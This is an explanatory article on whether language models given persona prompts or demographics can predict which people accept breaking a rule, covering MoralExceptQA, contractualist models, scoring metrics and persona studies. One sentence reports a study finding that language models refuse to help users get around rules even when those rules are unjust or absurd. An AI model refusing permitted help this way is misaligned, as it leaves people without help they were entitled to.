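# Using personas and demographics to make language models predict who will accept a broken rule

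## Exception judgments and simulated respondents

An exception judgment is a person's verdict on whether breaking a known rule is acceptable in a particular case. Most people think that people should wait their turn and leave others' property alone. Most also accept that breaking these rules is sometimes acceptable, but they don't always agree on when. Psychologists study these judgments with vignettes, short stories in which someone breaks a rule or wants to, followed by a question such as "Is that OK?" Researchers now give the same kind of story to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some researchers test whether a model gives the answer that most people give. Others describe a respondent, the real person whose answer they want to predict, and ask the model for that person's verdict, which is much harder to get right.

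*When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) presents MoralExceptQA ("moral exception question answering"), a set of cases for testing whether language models can predict people's verdicts on breaking a rule. In one case, a traveller whose flight leaves in three hours wants to skip to the front of a line, and 4 of the 86 people surveyed (4.65%) said yes. In another, a diabetic customer who urgently needs sugar wants to order without waiting, and 76 of 86 (88.37%) said yes. In the paper, "moral flexibility" means the ability to tell when a rule should give way, including in cases one has never met before.

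### The cases in MoralExceptQA

The dataset has 148 vignettes about three rules. The rule against cutting in line is a social convention that people learn from those around them. The rule against interfering with someone else's property exists in many cultures, and children grasp it early. For the third, Jin and colleagues invented a summer camp rule against "cannonballing" into the pool (jumping in curled up, with a big splash), so that nobody could have learned the exceptions beforehand.

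| Rule | Vignettes | Participants | Vignettes where most people would break the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cutting in line | 66 | 403 | 50% |
| No interfering with property | 54 | 360 | 20.37% |
| No cannonballing | 28 | 149 | 50% |

All the participants lived in the United States and were recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Jin and colleagues limit their conclusions to that population. The data on queues come from several surveys. Awad, Levine and colleagues ran the largest for *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022). It covered lines at a deli, a bathroom and an airport security check, and 301 people remained after attention checks. The other 102 participants came from two small surveys about children lining up for a classroom snack.

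Within each rule, the stories stay nearly the same while a few features change: whether the breach defeats the rule's purpose, who gains from it and how much, and who suffers and how much. The queue stories vary how long the person would hold up the line, how badly off they would be if they had to wait, and whether they want the thing everyone else is queuing for. In the property stories, a stranger asks a man named Hank to do something to his neighbour's property, ranging from painting the mailbox blue to demolishing the house. The stranger offers him between $100 and $1 million or, in a sixth condition, threatens to kill his son. 3.33% of people would let Hank break all the neighbour's windows for $100, while 86.67% would let him paint over a mural by the neighbour's daughter to save his son.

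The pool stories vary the reason for the rule. The camp bans cannonballs either because the splashing ruins the children's art or because the noise distracts the children. When the rule was meant to protect the art, 31.67% of people accepted a cannonball by a girl so small that she makes no noise but still makes a big splash. When the rule was meant to keep the noise down and a bee was attacking the girl, about 70% accepted her jump.

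Jin and colleagues then gave each vignette a single label, 1 if most people would break the rule and 0 if most would keep it. The label is convenient for testing a model, but it doesn't show how divided people were. The traveller with three hours to spare and the small girl at the pool both get a 0, although almost a third of people would have let the girl jump. Jin and colleagues also compared each model's probabilities with the share of people who said yes, but their main scores use the labels.

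### What the rule is for and who could agree

The choice of features comes from contractualism, the view in moral philosophy that moral decisions should rest on what the people affected could agree to. Here it serves as a theory of how people actually reason. Awad and colleagues state explicitly that they study people's moral judgments, not whether those judgments are correct.

On this account, people treat a rule such as "don't cut in line" as a short summary of the rule's function. A queue's function might be to hand out a resource in an orderly way that treats everyone's claim as equal. Someone who waited, paid and got the wrong sandwich can go back to the front, because their claim has not yet been met. In a neater pair of cases from Awad and colleagues, a deli customer can usually step up and ask for tap water, but a customer who wants to buy a soda has to wait, even though the two requests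 might delay the line equally. If people considered only the minutes lost and gained, they should treat the two requests alike.

Awad and colleagues therefore propose that people combine three kinds of thinking. They apply the rule, which is quick. They may also weigh the outcomes or ask what the people involved would agree to, which both take more effort. One way to judge what people would agree to is to imagine that everyone felt free to act the same way and see whether things would go badly (psychologists call this universalization). Their survey measured these kinds of thinking separately by asking participants to estimate the delay, the benefit to the person cutting and the harm to the people in line, and to say what would happen if people could always cut for that reason.

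For the property stories the account fits in one line. Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment*, use this model from earlier work on Hank and his neighbour:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma(\text{offer} - \beta\,\text{comp})}}$$

Here $p$ is the predicted acceptability of the act, "offer" is what the stranger pays Hank, and "comp" is what it would cost to undo the damage. The parameter $\beta$ sets how much the damage counts relative to the money. When the offer equals $\beta$ times the repair cost, $p$ is one half, and $\gamma$ sets how sharply $p$ changes around that point. The intuition is that a large enough offer would let Hank compensate his neighbour many times over, so the neighbour would have said yes.

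The formula uses the same $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for everybody. To describe individuals, a researcher would need separate values for each person, since people may differ in sensitivity, meaning how much a feature such as harm changes their verdict. The formula would probably also need a constant for each person's leniency, meaning how readily they accept rule-breaking overall.

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, state the general version of the theory. The ideal agreement $x$ is the one that maximises

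$$\prod_{i=1}^{N} \Delta u_i(x)$$

where $\Delta u_i(x)$ is what person $i$ gains compared with no cooperation at all. Because this is a product and not a sum, it falls to zero as soon as one person gains nothing, so a huge benefit to Hank cannot by itself make up for a neighbour who gets nothing. Working this out for every case would be exhausting. Rules, on this view, are stored results of past bargains, cheap to apply and usually good enough, and it pays to think further only when the case is unusual and a lot hangs on it. There is some evidence that people behave this way. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-rational moral judgment*, varied the stakes in two dilemmas and found that people relied less on the general rule, and more on effortful reasoning, as the stakes rose. For language models the evidence was mixed.

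Contractualism is only one theory among several, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge, but it shows where disagreement could enter. Two people may have different ideas of what a queue is for, make different guesses about how long the diabetic customer will take, or agree on both and weigh them differently. A verdict of "not OK" doesn't show which of these differences is behind it.

### How well models predict the majority

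Jin and colleagues built the theory into a prompt called MoralCoT (for "moral chain of thought"). The model answers a series of questions, each presented with the vignette and all the earlier questions and answers. The questions cover the purpose of the rule, whether the breach is compatible with that purpose, and what anyone stands to gain or lose. The last question is whether, taking all this into account, it is OK to break the rule.

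With InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, the MoralCoT prompt reached an F1 score of 64.47%. (F1 combines the share of cases of a given kind that a model finds with the share of its claimed finds that are correct, averaged here over the permissible and impermissible cases.) InstructGPT without the questions scored 53.94%, and Delphi++, a model trained on about 1.7 million moral judgments, scored 58.27%. MoralCoT's result was the best of its time, but not a strong one. It got 66.05% of the vignettes right, against 60.81% for a program that always answers no. The kind of mistake changed more. Without the questions, 98.52% of InstructGPT's errors were refusals to allow an exception that most people allowed, and MoralCoT reduced that share to 66.96%.

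These numbers are out of date. Kwon and colleagues reran the test with an early version of GPT-4, a stronger model than InstructGPT. It scored 83.18% F1 when simply asked the question, but 67.01% when the MoralCoT questions were added. Any help the staged questions gave InstructGPT is therefore weak evidence that a model must be led through human reasoning steps to match human verdicts.

Kwon and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate features of each case, such as whether the art would be ruined or how much the child needed to jump. They passed the ratings to simple models of human judgment, some of them regressions fitted to people's verdicts. This reached an F1 of 84.34%, hardly better than asking GPT-4 for a verdict directly. The feature-based models were much better at predicting the share of people who said yes, missing it by about 10 percentage points on average, compared with 29 for GPT-4's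 direct answers. When asked directly, GPT-4 was good at predicting which side most people took but not how many took it. With feature ratings from people instead of GPT-4, F1 rose to 88.27%.

GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models may well do better on the same vignettes. But Jin and colleagues put the dataset online in 2022, so a recent model's high score could partly reflect memorization. Later studies mostly use other cases, and they don't all measure the same thing.

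Levine and colleagues wrote new stories about Hank and tested four reasoning models from 2025: o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1. In an easy case, the stranger offers ten cents to have concrete poured down the drains. In a hard one, he offers $1 million to have one flower replaced with a plastic one. A second set of stories put an AI agent in a similar position, for example with access to a colleague's private archive that holds an email the whole team needs. There the models were almost perfect on the easy cases, where keeping the rule is right. On the hard cases they did noticeably worse when asked for a bare yes or no, but were almost perfect when told to simulate a negotiation between everyone affected. Levine and colleagues set the correct answers themselves, by working out what would benefit everyone, which may explain why this result looks like the opposite of what Kwon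 and colleagues found with MoralCoT. Because the prompt and the correct answers were based on the same theory, the high scores are evidence that the models can follow the reasoning, but not much evidence that they can predict people.

Other work comparing models with real people has had uneven results. *Morality is Contextual* (2025) had models including Llama 8B and Qwen 80B judge six kinds of action in varying circumstances, choosing from three verdicts. The models generally agreed with human judgments only 44 to 46% of the time, while random guessing would give about 33%. Models have done better on cases where a rule's wording conflicts with its purpose. In one such vignette, a flat bans shoes to keep the floor clean, and a visitor wears brand-new shoes. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports that earlier studies of this type found very high correlations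 between human and model answers, though repeated answers from one model varied less than answers from a group of people.

Models do at least respond to circumstances. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that added context moved most models towards the rule-breaking option, by amounts that differed greatly between rules. The shift was about 0.13 on the study's scale for breaking a promise and almost zero for cheating. A model that accepts an exception may still not help a user make one. According to *Blind Refusal* (2026), language models refuse to help users get around rules even when the rules are unjust or absurd. It is also disputed whether good scores on any of these tests amount to moral competence. *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview of the field by the research lab MINT, describes models that beat non-experts on published vignettes, though several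 then did worse than people on new ones.

### Persona prompts

In all of these tests the model answers without knowing whose verdict it should predict. A persona prompt adds that information. It is a text that tells the model to answer as a described person or as a member of a described group. Here is one for a story like those in the classroom surveys, with an invented respondent:

> You are 41 years old and live in the United States. On a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), you place yourself at 2. Answer the next question as you would in a survey.
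>
> Some children are lining up for a snack. One girl had no breakfast and is very hungry, so she wants to go straight to the front. Is that OK or not OK? Reply only "OK" or "Not OK".

Deleting the first paragraph gives the no-persona baseline, in which the same model answers the same question with no information about the respondent. Because a model has leanings of its own, researchers need this baseline to tell what the description contributed. The rest of the wording has to stay fixed. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026), a study of whether persuasion changes how AI agents behave, contains a prompt about line-cutting with no persona, but it also lists what to consider (unfairness to those waiting, urgency, mere convenience) and tells the model not to assume that every case is impermissible. Comparing answers to that prompt with answers to the short question above would mix the effect of the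 persona with the effect of the advice.

It is well established that describing a person in the prompt changes what models write about morality. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, cites work by Simmons showing that models fit their moral justifications to whatever political identity the prompt mentions, which Simmons calls "moral mimicry". In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) also note that persona cues shift models' moral judgments. But these shifts don't show that models correctly predict people's judgments. A model could become stricter whenever the prompt mentions conservatism, even if real conservatives were no stricter than anyone else in cases involving hungry children.

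### The population, a subgroup or one person

Whether a prediction is correct depends on whose answer the researcher wants to predict. For the population, the answer in the diabetic customer's case is "yes", or 88% "yes" if the researcher also wants the split, and predicting it needs no persona. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024) put each question to GPT-4 twenty times, with a setting that lets the answers vary, and compared these "simulated participants" with ratings from human participants. The twenty answers differ by chance, and none of them represents a particular person.

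An example of a subgroup's answer is the share of conservatives over sixty who would let the diabetic customer go first. MoralExceptQA has little data for checking predictions of this kind. The surveys on the deli, the bathroom, the airport and Hank's neighbour recorded no demographics beyond residence in the United States, so they can't be used. The classroom and pool surveys did record age, ethnicity and political leaning, but with samples of 48, 54 and 149 people, very few fall in any one subgroup.

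Predicting individual answers means identifying, for example, which ten of the 86 people turned the diabetic customer down. Knowing a subgroup's majority answer isn't enough. If 60% of a group would allow an exception, a model that answers "yes" for every member is wrong about four people in ten. The traveller and the diabetic customer also leave little to predict at the individual level, because giving everyone the majority's answer is wrong for only 14 of the 172 responses. For the small girl at the pool, the majority's answer is wrong for 19 of 60 people, and knowing something about the respondent could help in divided cases like hers.

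Jin and colleagues acknowledge that individuals differ in these judgments, and say that they model the population trend. The surveys behind their dataset suit that purpose better than individual prediction. Awad and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to the deli, the bathroom or the airport, so nobody judged both the traveller and the diabetic customer, and the data cannot show whether people who were strict about one would have been strict about the other. In the property survey, each person judged ten kinds of damage, but always for the same offer. Those answers could show how much the damage matters to a given person, but not whether a larger payment would have changed that person's mind.

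## Deciding what to predict and what counts as a good score

Before trying to predict individual verdicts, a researcher should work out how accurate a prediction would be if it ignored differences between individuals. The usual choice is the majority baseline, which predicts that everyone will give the answer most people gave to that case. In the case of the diabetic customer, this baseline is right for 88% of people.

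A persona prompt can improve on this only by identifying the few people who disagreed, and each person it wrongly identifies lowers its score. Suppose a model correctly identifies five of the ten people who turned the diabetic customer down, but wrongly predicts that six others did too. It has found half of the dissenters and misclassified only 8% of everyone else, so its predictions capture some real differences between respondents. But its accuracy is 87%, slightly below that of a program that predicts "yes" every time.

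### Cases where people disagree

Divided cases leave more room, but the small girl at the pool is probably not one of them. Jin and colleagues scored survey answers as 1 for "Definitely OK", 0.75 for "Maybe OK", 0.5 for "Maybe Not OK" and 0.25 for "Definitely Not OK", then took the mean. Her 31.67% is therefore an average score on a scale that starts at 25%, not the share of people who would let her jump. At most about 13% of people could have chosen either "OK" answer, so her case is roughly as one-sided as the diabetic customer's. The queue and property figures are shares of people, because those surveys asked for a yes or no.

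In an invented example, two groups of equal size judge the same story, and 80% of the first group and 60% of the second accept the exception. Overall, 70% accept, so predicting "yes" for everyone is 70% accurate. Knowing a respondent's group doesn't improve that accuracy, because most people in both groups accept and the best prediction is still "yes" for everyone.

The knowledge does improve the probabilities, and log loss measures that:

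$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[y_i\ln p_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\right]$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if respondent $i$ accepts the exception and 0 if not, and $p_i$ is the predicted probability of acceptance. A lower log loss is better. Predicting 50% for everyone always gives a log loss of 0.693, while putting 99% on the wrong answer gives 4.6 for that respondent. In the invented case, predicting 70% for everyone gives 0.611, and predicting 80% for one group and 60% for the other gives 0.587. A 20-point gap between two groups is large, but predicting it reduces the log loss by only 4%.

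Knowing a person's group improves accuracy only if the groups' acceptance rates fall on opposite sides of 50%. If 70% of one group and 40% of another group of the same size accept, the majority baseline is right for 55% of people, and knowing the group raises that to 65%. Log loss falls from 0.688 to 0.642.

### Four scores for the same prediction

Besides accuracy and log loss, a researcher might want to measure individual-level correlation and the spread ratio. For a single question, individual-level correlation is the correlation across people between predicted and real answers. It is high when the model gives higher predictions to the people who are more accepting. The spread ratio is the standard deviation of the simulated answers divided by that of the real ones. It is 1 when simulated people differ as much as real people do, and 0 when all the simulated people give the same answer.

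The invented 80/60 case shows how far these scores can diverge:

| Prediction for each respondent | Accuracy | Log loss | Individual-level correlation | Spread ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% for everyone | 70% | 0.611 | undefined | 0 |
| The group's rate, 80% or 60% | 70% | 0.587 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| A random yes or no, drawn at the group's rate | 60% | does not apply | 0.05 | 1 |

The last two rows use the same knowledge. Drawing a random answer for each respondent gives the simulated population the right amount of disagreement, but it matches fewer individuals than answering "yes" for everyone, because the random "no" answers mostly go to people who said "yes". A persona prompt that asks for one answer, with the model's randomness switched on, works much like the last row. A researcher who wants to predict individuals would do better to ask for a probability or average many answers from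 the same persona. Single draws are better for simulating a realistic population, but their accuracy score will probably be poor.

Correlation can mislead too, because constant errors don't affect it. If a model predicts that everyone is two points stricter than they really are on a ten-point scale, its predictions can still correlate perfectly with the real answers.

### Why good scores for a population don't carry over

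Like GPT-4, MoralCoT was better at picking the majority's side than at estimating the split in the original MoralExceptQA results. Its F1 score was 64%, against 52% for GPT-3, an older model. Jin and colleagues also calculated cross entropy, which is log loss with the real shares of yes and no in place of single answers. On that measure, where lower is better, MoralCoT scored 3.20 and GPT-3 scored 0.72. MoralCoT's average could be that high only if it often gave probabilities close to 0% or 100% for vignettes that divided people. Predicting 50% for every vignette would score 0.693, and no model in the comparison did better.

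These models are old, and newer ones can be very good at estimating what people think on average. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used ratings of 555 everyday scenarios, made by pairing 37 behaviours with 15 situations (laughing at a job interview, reading in church). The 555 American participants each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The models estimated each scenario's average rating. GPT-4.5 was off by 0.68 points on average, which was closer than any participant came with their own ratings. When the models had to answer in whole numbers, as the participants did, GPT-4.5 beat 99.6% of participants, Gemini 2.5 Pro 98.7%, GPT-5 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 96.0%.

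This result concerns social appropriateness, not exception judgments, and it doesn't show how well a model predicts individuals. The participants gave their own opinions, so those who were far from the average were not wrong about what they thought. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that the people and the model had different tasks, but defend the comparison by arguing that a person's rating of appropriateness is really an estimate of a shared norm. That may be reasonable for studying knowledge of norms, but a researcher who wants to know why one person objects to something most people accept needs the deviations that this comparison treats as errors. A model that knew every average perfectly and gave it as its prediction for everyone would beat all 555 people on this test. However, its predictions for a given scenario would all be the same, so its individual-level correlation within that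 scenario would be undefined.

Two scores in the study also ranked GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 differently. GPT-5's estimates explained more of the variance in the real averages (91% against 89%), but they were further off in absolute terms (0.81 points against 0.68). The models' mistakes tended to go in the same direction, so averaging several models would remove only part of the error. For example, all four rated mumbling at the movies as much less appropriate than people did, perhaps because their estimates didn't reflect that it is the considerate way to talk in a cinema.

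When a study correlates answers across questions, a model that knows only the average answers can easily seem to predict individuals. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, gave GPT-5.4 the demographics of 2,012 people in Singapore who had answered the World Values Survey, a large international poll. Part of the survey asks how justifiable various acts are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). For 19 such acts, the simulated averages correlate with the real ones at 0.94 (calculated from the averages in the paper, for the version that asked a few questions at a time). GPT-5.4's answers reflected that Singaporeans object to theft much more than to divorce.

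On theft itself, however, GPT-5.4 answered 1 for every simulated respondent, every time, which is the same as the majority baseline. That answer is right for at least two-thirds of people, because with a real average of 1.33, at most a third could have chosen a higher number. But it doesn't show which people were more tolerant of theft.

A little algebra explains the gap. Write person $i$'s answer to question $j$ as

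$$y_{ij} = m_j + d_{ij}$$

where $m_j$ is the average answer to that question and $d_{ij}$ is how far this person departs from it. Suppose the averages differ between questions with a standard deviation of 2, people depart from them with a standard deviation of 1, and the two are unrelated. A model that predicts $m_j$ for everybody will then correlate at about 0.89 with a typical person's answers across questions. On any single question it cannot tell two people apart. The same would happen with queue stories, since nearly everyone is more willing to make way for an emergency than for a whim. Subtracting each question's average from both the real and the predicted answers before correlating them removes the illusion.

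### Checking what the persona contributed

One way to build the no-persona baseline is to ask the model each survey question without a persona, as many times as the survey had participants, as *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) does. This gives a full set of answers, including the model's random variation, to compare with the persona answers.

*Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) matched the two conditions more closely. For each of more than 70,000 pairs of an American respondent and a World Values Survey question, the study ran the same prompt with and without a description of the respondent, covering up to eight attributes such as age, income and religion. It also included a program that guesses at random. The personas did not clearly improve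 the predictions overall, and in many cases made them significantly worse. The models, Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B, are small and far behind today's best, and the 31 questions came from a general survey, so the result may not hold for a strong model judging exceptions.

A persona prompt can beat the no-persona baseline even if the profiles don't help predict how individuals will respond. If a model is too strict, and any mention of a human respondent makes it less strict, then every persona will improve its score, including the wrong one. Researchers can test for this by giving each respondent someone else's profile and running the predictions again. This keeps the same set of profiles and removes only the match between profile and person, so any general effect of having a persona should remain.

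In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies*, Shrestha, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran this test on judgments unrelated to morality. They asked 673 American adults to watch two short Instagram videos each and rate how arousing, dramatic and novel the videos were. They gave Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3 Omni the same videos, along with each viewer's demographics and sensation-seeking score. They measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which, unlike an ordinary correlation, is lower when a model's ratings are consistently too high or too low.

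Gemini and Qwen both scored 0.14 with the real profiles. With profiles shuffled between people, Gemini fell to 0.02 and Qwen only to 0.12, so nearly all of Gemini's agreement depended on having the right person's profile, but little of Qwen's did.

Neither score was good, since agreement between human viewers was about twice as high, at 0.29. Gemini scored poorly partly because its ratings were too low, averaging 2.66 on a seven-point scale where people averaged 3.51. Its ordinary correlation with the individual ratings was 0.38, compared with 0.24 for Qwen.

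When shuffling the profiles makes no difference, the profiles may simply contain no useful information. Shrestha and colleagues tested this by training a conventional statistical model (a random forest) on features of the videos, then adding the viewer profiles. The profiles explained a further 2.6 percentage points of the variance in people's ratings. This gain was small but reliable, so the profiles did contain information that Qwen failed to use. The same check would be worth running on exception judgments before concluding that a language model is failing to use demographics. If adding age and politics to a regression fitted to the real answers doesn't improve its predictions, a better prompt is unlikely to help.

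### How consistent people are with themselves

We can't expect a model to predict someone's verdict perfectly if that person would answer differently next week. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people, nearly all of them British, the same six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.66 on average. About half of the ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. When 241 of the participants returned for a third round, their ratings correlated with those from the second at 0.74, and 12% crossed the midpoint.

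Most of these rating changes don't look like people changing their minds for good reasons. People who changed a rating between the first two rounds were more likely to change it again in the third. Only about a sixth of the changes came from people who said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind.

If each answer is a stable opinion plus some noise, a retest correlation of 0.66 means that a model's predictions could correlate with single answers at up to $\sqrt{0.66}$, or about 0.81. This limit is higher than 0.66 because a perfect prediction of the stable opinion contains no noise of its own.

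For yes/no predictions, the most useful figures on consistency come from choices between two kidney patients when only one kidney is available. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeated some of these choices over ten sessions in two weeks. In the larger of their two studies (82 participants), people gave the answer they individually chose more often at least 99% of the time when nearly everyone agreed on the patient, but only 86 to 88% of the time on contested pairs. The ceiling on accuracy is therefore lowest on contested cases, where a persona also has the most room to help.

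If someone chooses the same patient 86% of the time, a model that knows their usual choice can predict their answer 86% of the time. A model that copies a single earlier answer will match a new one only 76% of the time, assuming the person's lapses are independent of each other, because either answer could be a lapse.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins et al., 2025) found similar instability in a larger group of 404 people, who on average changed their answer to a repeated pair about 6 to 20% of the time. Models trained to predict each person's choices had an error rate 5 to 16% higher for the people whose answers and apparent decision rules changed the most than for the stable ones. None of these three studies used stories about breaking a rule, so their figures are only a rough guide to the ceiling for exception judgments.

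Some researchers adjust for the ceiling by dividing a model's accuracy by people's own consistency. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026), a critical review of how researchers validate simulated participants, reports scores of 85% and 88% calculated this way for models given extensive records of real people. Such scores are hard to interpret without the majority baseline on the same scale. Suppose people repeat their answers 80% of the time and a model is right 68% of the time. Its adjusted score is 85%. If the majority baseline, which uses no information about individuals, is right 70% of the time, its adjusted score is 88%, higher than the model's.

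It is clearer to report how much of the available room the model has used:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{majority baseline}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{majority baseline}}$$

If the baseline is 70% and the ceiling is 86%, a model that is right 75% of the time achieves 5 of the 16 possible percentage points of improvement, or just under a third. A model that does worse than the baseline gets a negative score.

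### Leniency and sensitivity

These scores say how well a prediction did, but not what the model got right about the person. A simple description of a respondent separates two things it could get right:

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{yes}) = a + u_i + (b + v_i)\,x_j$$

The logit of a probability $p$ is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which puts probabilities on a scale where effects can be added. The feature $x_j$ describes case $j$, for example 0 if the person cutting the line has no special need and 1 if the need is urgent. For the average respondent, $a$ is how acceptable the breach is without need, and $b$ is how much urgent need adds. Person $i$'s leniency, $u_i$, shifts their logit by the same amount in every case, and their sensitivity to need is $b + v_i$.

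If $a = -1$ and $b = 3$, the average respondent accepts cutting in line with a probability of 27% when there is no need and 88% when the need is urgent. A lenient person with $u_i = 1.5$ and ordinary sensitivity to need accepts at 62% and 97%. Someone with ordinary leniency and $v_i = -3$ accepts at 27% in both cases, because need makes no difference to them. This person therefore differs from the average respondent only when the need is urgent.

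A single answer therefore can't reveal sensitivity. Someone who says "yes" to the diabetic customer might be moved by need or might not mind line-cutting at all. Estimating sensitivity takes at least two answers, one with need and one without, and each is only a noisy yes or no. If a person judges $n$ cases, half of them with urgent need, and the answers are close to evenly split, the standard error of the estimated sensitivity is about $4/\sqrt{n}$, which is 1.3 for ten cases and 0.5 for sixty. If real people's sensitivities differ by about 1, ten cases are too few to tell who is more sensitive. The estimate is worse when the answers are nearly all yes or all no.

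The cases also have to vary systematically. If every urgent request in the survey is also a quick one, nobody can tell whether a respondent cares about the need or about the short delay. Keswani and colleagues avoided this by describing each kidney patient with eight features and, in most of their comparisons, drawing every feature independently at random. People judged 60 comparisons per session, enough to fit a separate model to each person:

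$$\ln\frac{P(\text{choose } A)}{P(\text{choose } B)} = \sum_F \beta_F^{(i)}\,(A_F - B_F)$$

Each weight $\beta_F^{(i)}$ is person $i$'s sensitivity to feature $F$, such as the years of life a patient would gain. The formula has no term for leniency, because choosing between two patients breaks no rule. A study of exception judgments would also have to estimate leniency. The pool survey in MoralExceptQA records demographics, but each person judged only 14 stories, and these differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one feature.

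Leniency is much easier to study, because large surveys already measure attitudes to rule-breaking. The World Values Survey includes questions on avoiding a fare on public transport, cheating on taxes, claiming benefits without entitlement and taking bribes. Its latest wave covers 94,728 people in 64 countries or territories. *WorldValuesBench* (2024) turns that wave into a test for language models by separating the demographic questions from the questions about values, so that a researcher can put a person's demographic answers into a prompt and have the model predict their answers about values.

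People who are lenient on one of the four rule-breaking questions tend to be lenient on the others, as they should be if leniency is a real trait. *Alternative Systems*, which combines this survey with its European counterpart for 128,839 people in 83 countries, reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.75. Alpha measures how consistently a set of questions ranks people, and with four questions, 0.75 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.43 between pairs of questions. *When Confidence in Institutions Backfires*, a study of 2,088 people in eight countries with openly available data, found 0.88. Besides leniency, differences between countries and some people's habit of favouring one end of any scale may contribute to this consistency.

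GPT-5.4's answers varied far less than real people's on two of these questions in Singapore. Real answers on fare evasion averaged 1.80, with a standard deviation of 1.66. Lam and colleagues got a simulated standard deviation of 0.38 when they asked a few questions at a time and 0.12 when they put the whole questionnaire into one prompt. The spread ratios were therefore 0.23 and 0.07. On tax evasion, they were 0.04 and about 0.01. Across all 19 acts, a simulated respondent gave exactly the real person's answer about 41 to 43% of the time. That rate means little unless we also know how often the most common answer to each question would have matched.

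The survey questions also leave out the circumstances. They ask whether avoiding a fare is justifiable, but not whether it is justifiable for someone who has lost their wallet and has to reach a hospital. They can show whether a model predicts who is lenient, but without $x_j$ they can't show whether it predicts in which circumstances each person would accept a broken rule. To answer both questions, a dataset would need each person's demographics and their judgments of dozens of stories that vary need, harm and delay independently, with some stories repeated a week later. None of the datasets described here has all of this for rule-breaking.

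## Choosing what to tell the model about the respondent

Most persona prompts describe the respondent with demographics, a value profile (a short text about what the person values), examples of the person's past judgments, or a full survey record. The table shows what each might look like for the invented respondent who judged the hungry girl in the snack line.

| Description | What the model might read | What the researcher has to collect |
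|---|---|---|
| Demographics | "41 years old, lives in the United States, leans conservative" | A handful of answers, which most surveys ask for anyway |
| Value profile | "Thinks rules should apply equally to everyone, but makes allowances for illness" | A few sentences from the respondent, or enough past judgments to infer them |
| Past judgments | "Would let a diabetic customer go first, but not a traveller with three hours to spare" | The respondent's verdicts on a set of similar cases |
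| Full survey record | Hundreds of answers about personality, money, work and politics | Two hours or more of each respondent's time, or access to an existing survey panel |

The studies that compare these descriptions mostly used other tasks, such as rating offensive comments or answering opinion polls. Their results are still fairly consistent about which descriptions are worth the effort.

### Demographics on their own

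Demographics are the easiest description to provide, but early results with them were weak. In *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*, Beck, Schuff and colleagues (2023) tested 17 language models on seven datasets of texts that people had labelled, for example as toxic or not. Two of the datasets recorded who each person was, so the models could be tested on predicting individuals' labels. Adding a person's demographics to the prompt raised InstructGPT's accuracy from 43% to 44% for toxicity and from 34% to 37% for sentiment (how positive or negative a text is). In the toxicity data, 52% of the labels were "not toxic", so always giving that label would probably have been more accurate than InstructGPT with or without demographics.

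The wording of the prompt often affected the answers more than the demographics did. When Beck and colleagues paraphrased the instruction for the sentiment task and kept the demographics the same, one model, OPT-IML, changed 35% of its answers. Models whose answers changed more when demographics were added didn't become more accurate.

Those models are old. A current one would handle a paraphrase better, but it won't necessarily make much use of demographics. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) gave models including Gemini 2.5 Pro randomly chosen demographics and asked for moral ratings. An age difference of about 16 years changed the ratings by at most 0.22 points, and usually by less than 0.10. Age may have just as little effect on people's ratings, but the study couldn't check this because its human data had no individual demographics.

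### Measuring what a description adds

To compare descriptions fairly, a researcher must give each one to the same model and see how much the predictions improve. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) did this in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*. They used one language model, the encoder, to write value profiles and another, the decoder, to predict ratings from them.

The procedure randomly splits one person's ratings into two parts. The encoder reads the first part and writes a value profile that would explain those ratings. The decoder reads the profile and an item from the second part, and gives a probability for each possible rating. Sorensen and colleagues prompted the encoder without training it. They trained the decoder (Gemma 2 9B, a small open model) on ratings from half of the people and tested it on the other half.

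They also trained separate copies of the decoder on other descriptions of the same people: their demographics, the past ratings themselves, and nothing at all. The usable information in a description is how much it lowers the log loss on the held-out ratings:

$$I(\text{description}) = L(\text{no description}) - L(\text{description})$$

In the invented 80/60 case, the log loss was 0.611 with no information about the respondent, and knowing the person's group provides 0.024 units of usable information. If past judgments lowered the loss to 0.511 and a value profile lowered it to 0.541, the judgments would provide 0.100 units and the profile 0.070, so the profile would have kept 70% of the usable information in the judgments.

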